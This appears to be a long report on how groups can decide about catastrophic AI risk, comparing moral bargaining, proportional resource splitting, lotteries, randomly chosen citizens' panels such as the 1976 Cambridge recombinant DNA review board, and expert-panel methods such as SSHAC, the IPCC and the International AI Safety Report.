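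Plant (2022) considers a similar worry in *Wheeling and dealing*, that a stronger moral theory would overpower a weaker one. He expects the stronger party to usually hold back, because the weaker one could later refuse to cooperate on something that matters more to the stronger party. This is plausible for two people who regularly meet for dinner, but a developer that expects its next system to give it a decisive lead might not expect to need anyone's cooperation again.

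Even an option that neither side would choose can shift the result. Suppose the default is each side's worst available outcome, as in the last row of the table, and someone adds a plan worth −1 to the pessimists and 0 to the optimists. This lowers what the pessimists would get if the talks failed, so their say over the pace drops from 100% to 69%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt sensibly suggest ignoring any option that is worse for one party than some alternative and no better for the others.

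The parties can also lie about their values. In the coin-toss case, the pessimists could claim to value the pace at only 0.6 and the budget at 0.4. Giving up the budget would then look like a larger sacrifice, so the formula would give them full control of the pace in return, which is really worth 0.9 to them, and the optimists would get 0.6. The pessimists would gain by understating how much the danger matters to them, whereas under an average they gain by exaggerating their fears.

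### How the agenda changes the bargain

The two sides do well in the example because they bargain over the pace and the budget together. If they settled each issue separately, with a coin toss as the default, neither side could offer the other anything in return for giving way. Both coin tosses would go ahead, and each side would expect 0.5 again. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore eliminate the gains from bargaining by scheduling the two issues for separate meetings.

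Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. It is one of their two main reasons for tentatively rejecting bargaining in favour of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest weighted average of its value under each moral theory. Bargaining over every decision at once would solve the problem, but nobody can list all the decisions they will ever face.

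Hänni and Popper (2023) show in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* that the inconsistency remains even when each bargain is reasonable on its own. In their example, two parties with equal weight bargain first over a choice worth 1 to whichever wins it, then over one worth 2 to the first party and 1 to the second. If failing to agree is worth nothing to either, both bargains end in an even lottery. An even lottery is the best result for the group only if it weights the two parties' utilities equally in the first bargain and gives the second party's utility twice the weight of the first's in the second bargain. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a group that wants to maximise expected utility and respect unanimous preferences should use the same weights throughout, so Hänni and Popper conclude that Nash bargaining is rational for a single decision but not for a series.

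Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should bargain over the largest package she can decide on now. This works fairly well for a committee that is deciding both the pace and the budget. It helps less with AI policy over several years, because members can't commit their successors, and it doesn't stop an agenda-setter from separating the two issues.

The moral parliament has its own version of the problem. Suppose three equal camps rank building now, delaying and a ban as follows:

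| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build | Delay | Ban |
| 2 | Delay | Ban | Build |
| 3 | Ban | Build | Delay |

The third camp thinks a delay would only let a less careful rival catch up. If the parliament votes on two options at a time, building beats delay, delay beats a ban and a ban beats building, each by two to one, so the outcome depends on which pair it votes on first. Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as a major theoretical defect, but argue that any method that resists extreme views will probably have some defect of this kind.

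### A small party with enormous stakes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can let a very unlikely theory determine the choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who could save a child from malaria or fund a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. The donor thinks the charity's religion is almost certainly false, but if saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life, even a tiny credence is enough to redirect the money. Some people similarly worry that anyone who describes an extreme enough AI catastrophe will win every argument.

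Nash bargaining mostly prevents this. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by ten, or by a trillion, multiplies every option's score by the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change. If a party with 1% of the weight wants to stop a launch, the rest want to proceed, and failure to agree would give each side its worst outcome, then the formula gives that party a 1% chance of getting its way, however bad it thinks a launch would be.

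A party that cares about only one issue may even end up with less say over it than if it also cared about others. If the pessimists in the coin-toss example cared only about the pace, their say over it would fall from 90% to 87.5%, because giving up the budget would no longer be a sacrifice for them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out an exception for the case of two options. Suppose the 1% party thinks failed talks would be no worse than a launch, so it has nothing to lose by walking out. If failure would be more than 100 times as bad for everyone else as giving in, the formula gives the small party what it wants. A few people able to do enormous damage could be in that position, so the method is better at limiting the influence of a party with extreme fears than that of a party able to make extreme threats.

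Whether this resistance is desirable depends on who is right. The formula treats a fanatic the same as someone who has correctly seen that a system could cause extinction, because its result does not depend on whether one side thinks the stakes are larger than the other does. If the group has good reason to believe a warning, it can respond only by giving more weight to the party that raised it. To do that, it would need to judge how likely each side is to be right, just as it would when choosing weights for a linear pool.

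### Dividing resources in proportion

Lloyd's example is a banker who is 60% sure that the best use of her donations is global health and 40% sure that it is fighting climate change. His property-rights approach treats each moral theory as the owner of a matching share of her money, which it can spend or trade. These two theories have nothing to trade, so she gives 60% to global health and 40% to fighting climate change.

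Trade matters when different decisions are important to different theories. In another of Lloyd's examples, two theories with equal credence are each given half of a budget today and half of a later one. If each theory's share is spent on the option it ranks highest, the result has a value of 750 under each theory. If one theory determines all of today's spending and the other determines all of the later spending, the value under each is 1,100.

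Lloyd objects that Nash bargaining penalises parties that dislike risk. Suppose the health theory in his first example were risk-averse and ranked a guaranteed 36% of the money equal to a 60% chance of all of it. If the default were a lottery, the formula would give that theory only about half the money instead of 60%. It would penalise AI pessimists in the same way if they disliked risk more than optimists did, although caution seems a poor reason to give someone less influence over a dangerous technology.

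Plant's version, internal bargaining, also divides a person's resources among views in proportion to her credence in each. He thinks someone who gives 10% credence to the philosopher Peter Singer's view, that people in rich countries should give away much of their wealth, would donate roughly 10%. Under expected choiceworthiness, he says, she would face pressure to give away nearly everything she could spare. Under internal bargaining, she would fund both causes if she was 60% sure that reducing existential risk was the priority and 40% sure that helping the global poor was.

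Some philanthropists already divide their money in a similar way. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, practises "worldview diversification", putting significant resources behind each of several worldviews. It has suggested treating worldviews as agents that make deals, so that, for example, one gets more capital when it has unusually good opportunities. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, approaches like this distribute billions of dollars, although the rationale is somewhat imprecise.

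Splitting can also waste money. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between one theory that favours more births and another that favours fewer. On each theory, a unit of spending is worth 10 if it goes to that theory's own cause, −10 if it goes to the opposing cause and 3 if it goes to malaria nets. An even split between the two causes cancels out to 0 on both theories, while spending everything on nets is worth 3 per unit on both, so a bargain between the theories would favour nets. Equal spending on campaigns for and against an AI ban could cancel out in the same way, and both sides might prefer to pay for better security at AI laboratories.

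Lloyd does not think people should respond to uncertainty about facts in the same way. He notes that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put that share in stocks. This looks like a bias, since the number of funds of each type is little evidence of which investments are better.

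A proportional split can be a mistake even when it is based on well-founded credences. Suppose a donor has $100 for two safety projects, only one of which can work, and thinks the first has a 60% chance of being the right one and the second 40%. A proportional split would put an expected 0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $40 = $52 into the right project, compared with an expected $60 if the first project got everything. Spreading the money could still be sensible if each extra dollar did less good than the last, but the best division would match the credences only by coincidence.

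Lloyd gives three reasons for treating moral uncertainty differently:

- People who disagree only about facts can measure the possible outcomes on the same scale, whereas he argues that rival moral theories have no common scale.
- Choosing the option with the highest expected value pays off over many independent gambles, such as rolls of a die. A moral theory that is right about one choice will be right about every choice of exactly the same kind, so a person can't rely on her mistakes averaging out.
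- Moral theories themselves disagree about how to handle risk. If people had to handle moral uncertainty as they handle factual uncertainty, they would be unsure how to deal with their moral uncertainty, then unsure how to deal with that, and so on without end.

The second reason is weak for AI, because a catastrophe that could happen only once has no long run either. The first is much stronger. The five panel members share the same values and differ only about the risk, so they already have a common scale. They should merge their estimates and choose the better option instead of giving each estimate its own share of the decision.

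Coefficient Giving describes differences between worldviews as a mixture of uncertainty about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty, which can be very hard to separate. Lloyd's argument for dividing resources applies only to the moral part. A group could therefore try to agree on probabilities first and bargain over values afterwards, but people who expected to do badly in the bargaining would have a reason to misreport their probability estimates.

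Opposed parties may also agree to pay for evidence, because each expects it to support their own view. In one of Lloyd's examples, an infallible oracle could tell a person which of two moral theories is right. Without the oracle, the theories' representatives would settle on a compromise worth 900 to each. With it, the winner would control all the resources and get 1,000, minus the oracle's fee. Each representative is certain of winning, so both would pay up to 100. Similarly, a law requiring AI safety tests could win support from both optimists and pessimists if each group expects the results to prove it right.

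### What the parties can't split

Money, computing power and researchers' time are easy to divide, but a proportional division is fair only if each side can use its share without imposing the consequences on the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that splitting a donation is attractive partly because the two charities' work is independent. If optimists received 60% of a country's computing power and used it to build a system that could kill everyone, the pessimists would be in danger too, despite controlling the other 40%. A division of computing power would therefore need limits on what either side could build.

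A decision to launch such a system can't be divided. One response is to hold a lottery in which each party's chance of making the whole decision equals its weight, and to let the parties strike deals before the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues use an example to show how this can help. A flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can save either group but not both, and dividing the rescue materials between the shafts would kill them all. If the rescuer does nothing, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries will survive.

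The rescuer is torn equally between counting all the animals the same and counting a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Doing nothing saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On the first view, that is 18 animals, compared with an average of 15 for a coin toss between the shafts. On the second, it is the equivalent of 6 + 12/4 = 9 giraffes, compared with an average of 7.5 for the coin toss. Doing nothing is better on both views, so bargaining between them leads the rescuer to do nothing rather than toss the coin.

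Sometimes the parties have no such compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues also imagine someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that this would be wrong. A lottery would give the man a 10% chance of being killed. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to pick the option with the best chance in the lottery, which here means not pushing the man.

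If the panel of five found no compromise, A, B and C would vote to proceed and D and E to stop, so the lottery would give the launch a 60% chance. The alternative rule, like majority rule, would make the launch certain. D and E should therefore prefer the lottery, which also gives A, B and C a reason to offer them a deal. Nobody could control the lottery, since each member's vote would move the probability by at most 20 percentage points. Any rule that permits a launch gambles with people's lives if the system might be dangerous, so opponents can't reject the lottery on that ground alone.

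A better objection is that a launch may be irreversible, while a refusal lasts only until the next draw. If a group held a lottery every year, a party with 10% of the votes would have an 88% chance of winning at least once in twenty years. Repeated lotteries would eventually let a small minority launch a system that almost everyone else opposed, much as if any developer were free to act alone. A single draw would avoid this, but the group couldn't reconsider when it learned more.

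Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's second main objection to Nash bargaining is that it treats a coin toss for an entire donation as no worse than splitting the money, if both have the same expected value for every party. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss. For AI, the formula could rate a carefully supervised delay and a coin toss between launching immediately and never launching equally, even though the result of the toss has nothing to do with whether the system is safe.

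A lottery seems acceptable for deciding which research team uses a supercomputer first, because the other teams can use it later and nobody outside the teams is put at risk. Even if a lottery gives each side a fair chance, it is much harder to defend for a system that might kill people all over the world.

Without a lottery, the group still needs a default for when the talks fail. A temporary halt is attractive because the group can lift it later, but it would let the pessimists hold out. In the earlier example, it left the optimists with 0.30, compared with 0.64 when the default was a coin toss. If the halt ended on a set date unless both sides renewed it, the pessimists would have something to lose by refusing every offer, but the optimists could then wait for that date.

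## What can panels of randomly chosen citizens decide?

A citizens' panel gives part of the decision to randomly chosen people, most of whom have no position to defend, whereas in a bargain people who already hold strong views about AI settle the matter among themselves. Organisers give the panel members time and evidence, then ask what they recommend. Governments and other organisations have held more than 1,000 of these panels, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026).

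### From 7,000 letters to 40 citizens

Organisers usually write to a random sample of residents, then draw a panel from those who volunteer, using quotas so that it resembles the population in age, sex and education. Members read briefing papers, question experts and talk in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure everyone can speak. They then draft recommendations and often vote on them. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, members answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussions instead of making joint recommendations, and the organisers publish how the answers changed.

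The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva organised a citizens' panel on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the panel. The centre wrote to people, asking them to complete a survey and say whether they could attend for four days.

| Stage | People | With higher education | Well to the right politically |
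|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | Not known | Not known |
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for the panel | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

People with degrees were more likely to volunteer, and people on the right were less likely. The organisers partly corrected for this by adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection. Their stated criteria did not include opinions of AI, although the survey had asked about them. That omission could matter a lot on a panel about catastrophe, because worried people have more reason to give up two weekends.

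Luck also matters in a group this small. Suppose 45% of the public would approve a launch after hearing the evidence. A purely random panel of 40 would still have a majority in favour about 21% of the time, and a panel of 150 about 9% of the time. A close vote on one panel is therefore weak evidence of what an informed public would want.

On their first weekend, the Swiss members heard from experts and two national politicians, and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend, they narrowed these to five issues and wrote 20 proposals, voting to choose between competing ideas. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical standards, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

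None of the five issues was about AI causing a catastrophe, although 63% of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members came closest with a general call to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange brought together 99 people for one day in spring 2026. They came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, and were not a random sample. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI with randomly chosen members. They also wanted a law allowing private companies to use Scottish health data only if the public benefits.

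No randomly chosen panel seems to have taken catastrophic AI risk as its main question. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) proposes a worldwide assembly chosen by lot. The best precedent for citizens judging a danger that scientists disagree about is 50 years old and concerns genetics.

### The Cambridge review board

In the 1970s, biologists learned to move genes between unrelated organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Berger's *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (1978) describes the dispute that followed. Supporters hoped for cheap medicines and cures for genetic diseases. Critics feared that altered bacteria could cause new diseases, especially because the usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Nobody could recall an organism once it had escaped and spread. In June 1976 the US National Institutes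 of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines with four levels of containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, the type used for biological warfare research.

Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that a newspaper story alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who regularly sought confrontation with Harvard, to the plan. After two hearings, the city council voted five to four to pause P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the pause, and it set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to judge the danger to residents.

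The city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose the members in a letter to the council in August 1976. He appointed local residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have tried to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and had not already formed a view.

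The board had between seven and nine members, depending on the account. Sullivan appointed them rather than choosing them by lot, so he could have influenced the result. The board was also not entirely neutral, since one member, the academic Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group that had criticised the research.

The members met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. They unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. The most important extra rule required P3 experiments to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory.

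The council voted nine to none in February 1977 to turn the recommendations into law. The city's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also banned more hazardous experiments, set fines of $200 a day and required laboratories to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers. It created a permanent committee to review research proposals and inspect laboratories.

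People on both sides respected the process. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reported praise for the board from two biologists, George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci voted for the ordinance after his proposal for a complete ban failed, but filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition. Some scientists were less content, including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, who complained that the city had forbidden work that the NIH allowed.

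The board decided which precautions would make the research acceptable in a crowded city, without resolving the scientific dispute. It concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known, according to *One city's concern*, a newspaper article from February 1977. The technique has not caused any known public health crisis, but this is weak evidence that the board judged well, because places without a citizens' board avoided one too.

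### Citizens set the limit, experts estimate the risk

The work on AI could be divided similarly. Citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable and later review whether companies and officials acted properly. Experts would estimate the risk and handle incidents, which require fast technical judgement and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Citizens could also agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency.

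This division assumes that experts can do their part without making value judgements. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) argues that values are part of technical analysis, and that citizens should help determine which values the analysis uses. Suppose, for example, that 100 of every 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and experts must choose the score at which a system fails a safety test.

| Pass mark | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that fail |
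|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 270 |
| Lenient | 20 | 45 |

The strict mark blocks 15 more dangerous systems but also 225 more safe ones. It is better only if releasing a dangerous system is more than 15 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Experts who report only that a system passed have already made that judgement for everyone else.

Pooling the experts' estimates creates the same problem. If citizens set the limit at 10% and the panel of five experts supplied the estimate, the experts could approve the launch by reporting their median or stop it by reporting their average. They would also influence the result if they chose what counts as a catastrophe.

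Citizens can't sensibly decide how much risk to accept without some idea of what the system could achieve and how dangerous it would be to wait, and experts disagree about both. The numerical limit they choose may also depend on how the organisers ask the question, as the public's estimates of extinction risk did. A panel would probably give more reliable answers if it chose between specific policies, much as the Cambridge board chose conditions for research.

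Values and facts are therefore separate enough for citizens and experts to have different jobs, but the two groups still need to work together. Experts could show how their estimate changes with each definition, pass mark and pooling rule, and citizens could choose among these before seeing which choice would permit the launch.

Cambridge's experience also shows how hard it is to keep reviewing conduct after public interest fades. Dahl (1977), in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*, reported that members of the original board advised the new committee on how to monitor research. By spring 1979, the committee had lost so many members that its chair warned it would soon be unable to enforce the rules. Scheffler found that the city had also repealed the rules by accident in 1978. The mistake was discovered when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory in 1980, and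 Biogen then helped the city revise the rules that would govern it. AI companies could come to know the rules better than a citizens' body reviewing them, so that body would need a permanent staff and a reliable way to replace members.

### How organisers and campaigners can steer a panel

Random selection makes it hard for optimists or pessimists to pack a panel, and each member of a 40-person panel has little voting power. The organisers have much more influence, because they choose the question, the briefing papers and the witnesses.

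In Switzerland, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that organised the panel, introduced AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average. They proposed long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. Edinburgh's participants also called for long-term funding for the UK's national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts.

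Neither result proves that the organisers steered anyone. Before the Swiss panel met, 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and people can have good reasons to become less worried as they learn more. The panel members also gave EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But they could not easily know what other experts would have told them, so their rating is limited evidence that the information was balanced.

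The wording of the question can exclude a danger. Sullivan asked the Cambridge board about harm to public health in the city, and it treated wider philosophical issues as outside its task. George Church, a geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental releases and left out bioterrorism. A panel that is asked only whether an AI system might escape human control could similarly overlook deliberate misuse.

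Outside campaigns can also influence members. During the pause in Cambridge, scientists set up street stalls and invited council representatives into their laboratories. Supporters of the research had the more polished case, according to Cambridge Day, though the data available then also favoured them. *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process* (Waddell, 1990) uses the board's experience to argue that emotional appeals play a vital part in science policy. Such appeals may help people work out what they care about, but they favour whichever side can afford the best speakers. AI companies could spend far more on a campaign than a few university departments could.

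Using AI tools can also weaken a panel about AI. Chwalisz and colleagues warn against having a language model summarize transcripts of a discussion and then presenting the summary to members as what they said. A company with an interest in the result might have built that model. The Swiss members avoided the problem by deliberating without AI.

Several safeguards would make capture harder. Optimists and pessimists could each nominate witnesses and check the briefing papers, and the panel could call witnesses of its own. The Cambridge board could hire scientific consultants, though only with the city manager's approval. A government could also have different organisers run separate panels on the same question. If the panels reached opposite conclusions, the government would know not to rely on any one of them.

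### Does discussion push people to extremes?

Chwalisz and colleagues, who support citizens' panels, cite research suggesting that the panels reduce polarisation. Some experiments on group discussion have found the opposite. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together about 60 people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Half the groups came from Boulder, a liberal city, and half from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Discussion made the liberal groups more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in the opinions members gave privately afterwards.

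The Colorado groups were made up of like-minded people, whereas citizens' panels deliberately mix people with different views. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular tendency for the groups to become more extreme or more uniform, or to move towards the views of socially advantaged members. Fishkin, a co-author, was partly evaluating his own method, but the study covered far more groups than the Colorado experiment.

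The two studies suggest that who is in a group and how it is run matter more than discussion itself. Neither directly tested whether the loudest person wins, or whether people can judge a small chance of an enormous disaster. A citizens' panel on AI could reduce the danger by mixing optimists and pessimists in every small group and taking votes in private. It should also publish how the votes split, because agreement within one group may reflect who happened to be in it, as with the cybersecurity experts whose two groups moved further apart after discussion.

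### What happens to the recommendations

Even a well-run panel may change very little. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 randomly chosen people between October 2019 and June 2020. The government had already set the goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and it asked the members how to reach that goal fairly. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter".

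The members produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways, and the government and parliament later weakened or dropped many others. In February 2021, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The promise probably made their disappointment worse, and it was hard to keep because politicians answer to millions of voters who had not attended the convention and might not accept its conclusions.

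The Cambridge board benefited from answering a narrow question for a council that had the legal power to act and a deadline set by the temporary pause. The Swiss panel was not tied to a decision, and its organisers describe its proposals as a basis for further discussion. A government that wanted an AI panel to matter could say in advance which decision the panel would inform, and commit to answering each recommendation publicly by a set date.

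A recommendation that becomes law still applies only where the government has authority. Councillor Barbara Ackermann argued against a ban in Cambridge because scientists would just work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Some did go elsewhere, including the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, who did important gene-cloning experiments at a biological warfare laboratory in Britain because he feared that the city's rules would delay his research.

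## How do official scientific panels handle members who disagree?

Even if citizens decide how much risk is acceptable, somebody has to estimate the risk, and governments usually give that job to an official panel. The panel can look for a statement that all its members accept, or it can report the range of their views. American earthquake specialists chose to report the range after two studies of the same nuclear power plants produced conflicting results.

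### Two studies of the same power plants

Engineers need to know how likely an earthquake is to shake a nuclear plant harder than it can withstand. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so experts can interpret the limited data very differently.

In the late 1980s, two projects estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covering 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, ran the other. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, though their medians were much closer.

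The two teams had combined expert opinion in different ways. To predict how hard the ground would shake, the Livermore team asked a group of experts to each weight the available models, and deliberately kept discussion among them to a minimum. In the industry's study, a few analysts at one consulting company chose and weighted three models. Nobody fully explained the gap, but Budnitz and colleagues concluded that such differences come mainly from procedure rather than the underlying science.

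Two studies can have the same median estimate but very different means. Suppose, as an invented example, that four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it. A second study with only the first four experts would have the same median and a mean 21 times lower.

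The linear pool is sensitive to high estimates. Budnitz and colleagues write that in some studies one expert's indefensibly high estimate had swamped all the others, producing a figure that nobody, including that expert, thought represented the field.

### Describing the field instead of agreeing on the answer

Budnitz chaired the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the NRC, the US Department of Energy and the industry's institute set up in 1993 to recommend a better method. The committee pointed out that "consensus" can mean four different things:

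- All the experts believe the same model or the same value.
- They all hold the same probability distribution.
- They agree that a combined distribution represents the group.
- They agree that a combined distribution represents the whole informed scientific community.

Experts using the SSHAC method aim to agree only on the views of the scientific community as a whole, which is usually the easiest kind of agreement to reach. In the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single model they would use, but when they spread weights across all the models, the weights they chose were remarkably similar.

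In the most elaborate version of the method, a facilitator (one person or a small team) asks a panel of experts for two sets of estimates. For the first, the experts study all the competing models, question the people who favour each one, and give their own estimates. For the second, each expert estimates what the wider community would conclude if it had the same information and discussions. The facilitator is responsible for the final distribution, and independent reviewers follow the project from the start.

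The facilitator can weight an outlier's view by the share of specialists who would agree with it. In one past study, an expert gave a probability of 100% to earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale throughout the northwestern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give that view a weight of one fifth. If the expert admitted that only one specialist in a hundred would agree, the committee thought one hundredth might be the right weight. The committee considers an expert an outlier only if the view is unusual and the expert, given every chance to defend it, can't support it with solid data or reasoning in the judgment of the facilitator and the other members.

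In the invented example, cutting the fifth expert's weight to one hundredth would lower the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000. That expert's estimate would still account for half of the mean.

If the panel of five on AI applied the same reasoning, its decision would depend on how many informed people share E's estimate of 60%. If only one in a hundred did, and the other four members split the remaining weight equally, the average would fall from 17.2% to 7.1% and the panel would proceed. If one in ten did, the average would be 11.9% and the panel would decline. Members could estimate this share with a survey, without first settling who is right. But they would have to agree on who counts as informed, and a survey of AI company staff could produce very different results from a survey of safety researchers.

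The method also describes what experts think rather than whether they are correct. Budnitz and colleagues say the question is whether a view is representative, partly because that is less personal than asking whether it is right. A lone expert who had correctly spotted a danger would get very little weight unless they convinced the others.

### Who can capture a SSHAC study?

A single outlying expert can no longer easily skew the result, but the facilitator has gained a lot of power. The facilitator helps to choose the experts, leads their discussions and can give them unequal weights, so a careless or biased one could presumably make the result worse. The National Research Council reviewed the committee's report and thought the report's most important message was that a careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation can improve the result.

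The method also subjects alarming estimates to more scrutiny than reassuring ones. Budnitz and colleagues see no reason to reduce an expert's weight if doing so would hardly change the answer, and they note that an unusually low estimate seldom changes the mean. On the AI panel, a facilitator following this advice would challenge E but not A, even if A's reasoning was worse. It would be fairer to check the evidence behind both the highest and lowest estimates.

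In later guidance from 2012, the NRC says the aim is to capture the full range of technically defensible interpretations. Experts shouldn't give a small weight to a model they consider completely unsupported just to make the range look wide. The NRC also accepts that nobody can realistically prove that a study has captured the full range, so confidence in the result has to come from the rigour of the process and from the reviewers. Yet it wants the reviewers to produce consensus reports and make every effort to avoid ending with a minority view. This could hide doubts that readers would want to know about.

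By 2009, organisations had used the more elaborate versions of the method in several projects. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) drew on workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, and they regard interaction between experts as the essential part of the method. That makes it promising for AI, because the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could describe each other's arguments well even though they never agreed. They might also have been able to agree on how opinion in the field was divided. But earthquake experts at least share physical models and keep receiving new measurements, while AI experts disagree about which kinds of evidence matter.

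### How the IPCC agrees on its words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988, emphasises agreed text much more. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes its process. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists selects the authors, considering their expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors try to reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. If they fail, they can describe alternative interpretations or use standard terms to express their uncertainty.

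Each likelihood term covers a range of probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. These definitions keep readers from understanding "unlikely" in completely different ways, but the terms are too coarse for some decisions about catastrophe. A and B could both call an AI catastrophe exceptionally unlikely even if B thinks it is ten times as probable as A does. Someone who would accept an extinction risk of no more than 0.28%, as in one of Growiec and Prettner's calculations, couldn't tell from that phrase whether to proceed.

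Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Once governments have approved the summary, they aren't supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations, so they bargain from a shared set of facts. This helps legitimacy because a government that has accepted every line will find it harder to dismiss the findings later.

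Line-by-line approval also gives governments a chance to shape the summary to suit their own interests. The scientists' veto should keep false statements out, but it protects less against a government that wants to remove a true statement or make it vaguer. The summary may therefore be accurate but omit the most uncomfortable finding.

Critics also worry about the scientists' own caution. Bommasani cites earlier researchers who argue that seeking consensus leads the IPCC to focus on expected outcomes, for which authors can agree on numbers, and to omit or downplay more extreme ones. In a well-known example, the IPCC projected in 2007 that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range excluded the full effect of faster-flowing ice sheets because the published research gave no basis for estimating it. The report disclosed the omission, but a reader who saw only the range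 could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

A panel can seek consensus and still report extremes, as long as it keeps the two separate. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range for sea level rise and added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out, although it had low confidence in that outcome. To do this, authors have to decide deliberately to include outcomes on which they can't agree.

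The problem would probably be worse for AI. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that published only what everyone accepted would therefore say the least about these risks, even though they matter most to the decision.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on the first full edition, published in 2025. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. A second edition followed in 2026.

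According to Bommasani, who was one of the 96, the report's main purpose is to bring evidence together and identify where scientists already agree, not to create agreement. It can therefore record a dispute as a finding. For example, the 2025 edition describes a broad consensus that openly released AI models should be judged by their "marginal" risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists, but experts still disagree about how large that risk is. Because the report separates the agreed method from the disputed size, a government can see what further research could settle.

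The report doesn't require its sources to be peer-reviewed, which makes sense in a field that moves faster than journals. Its writers instead judge the quality of each source, including whether it is open about its limitations and opposing views. This gives them considerable influence, since they can leave out an outlying view if they think the work behind it is poor.

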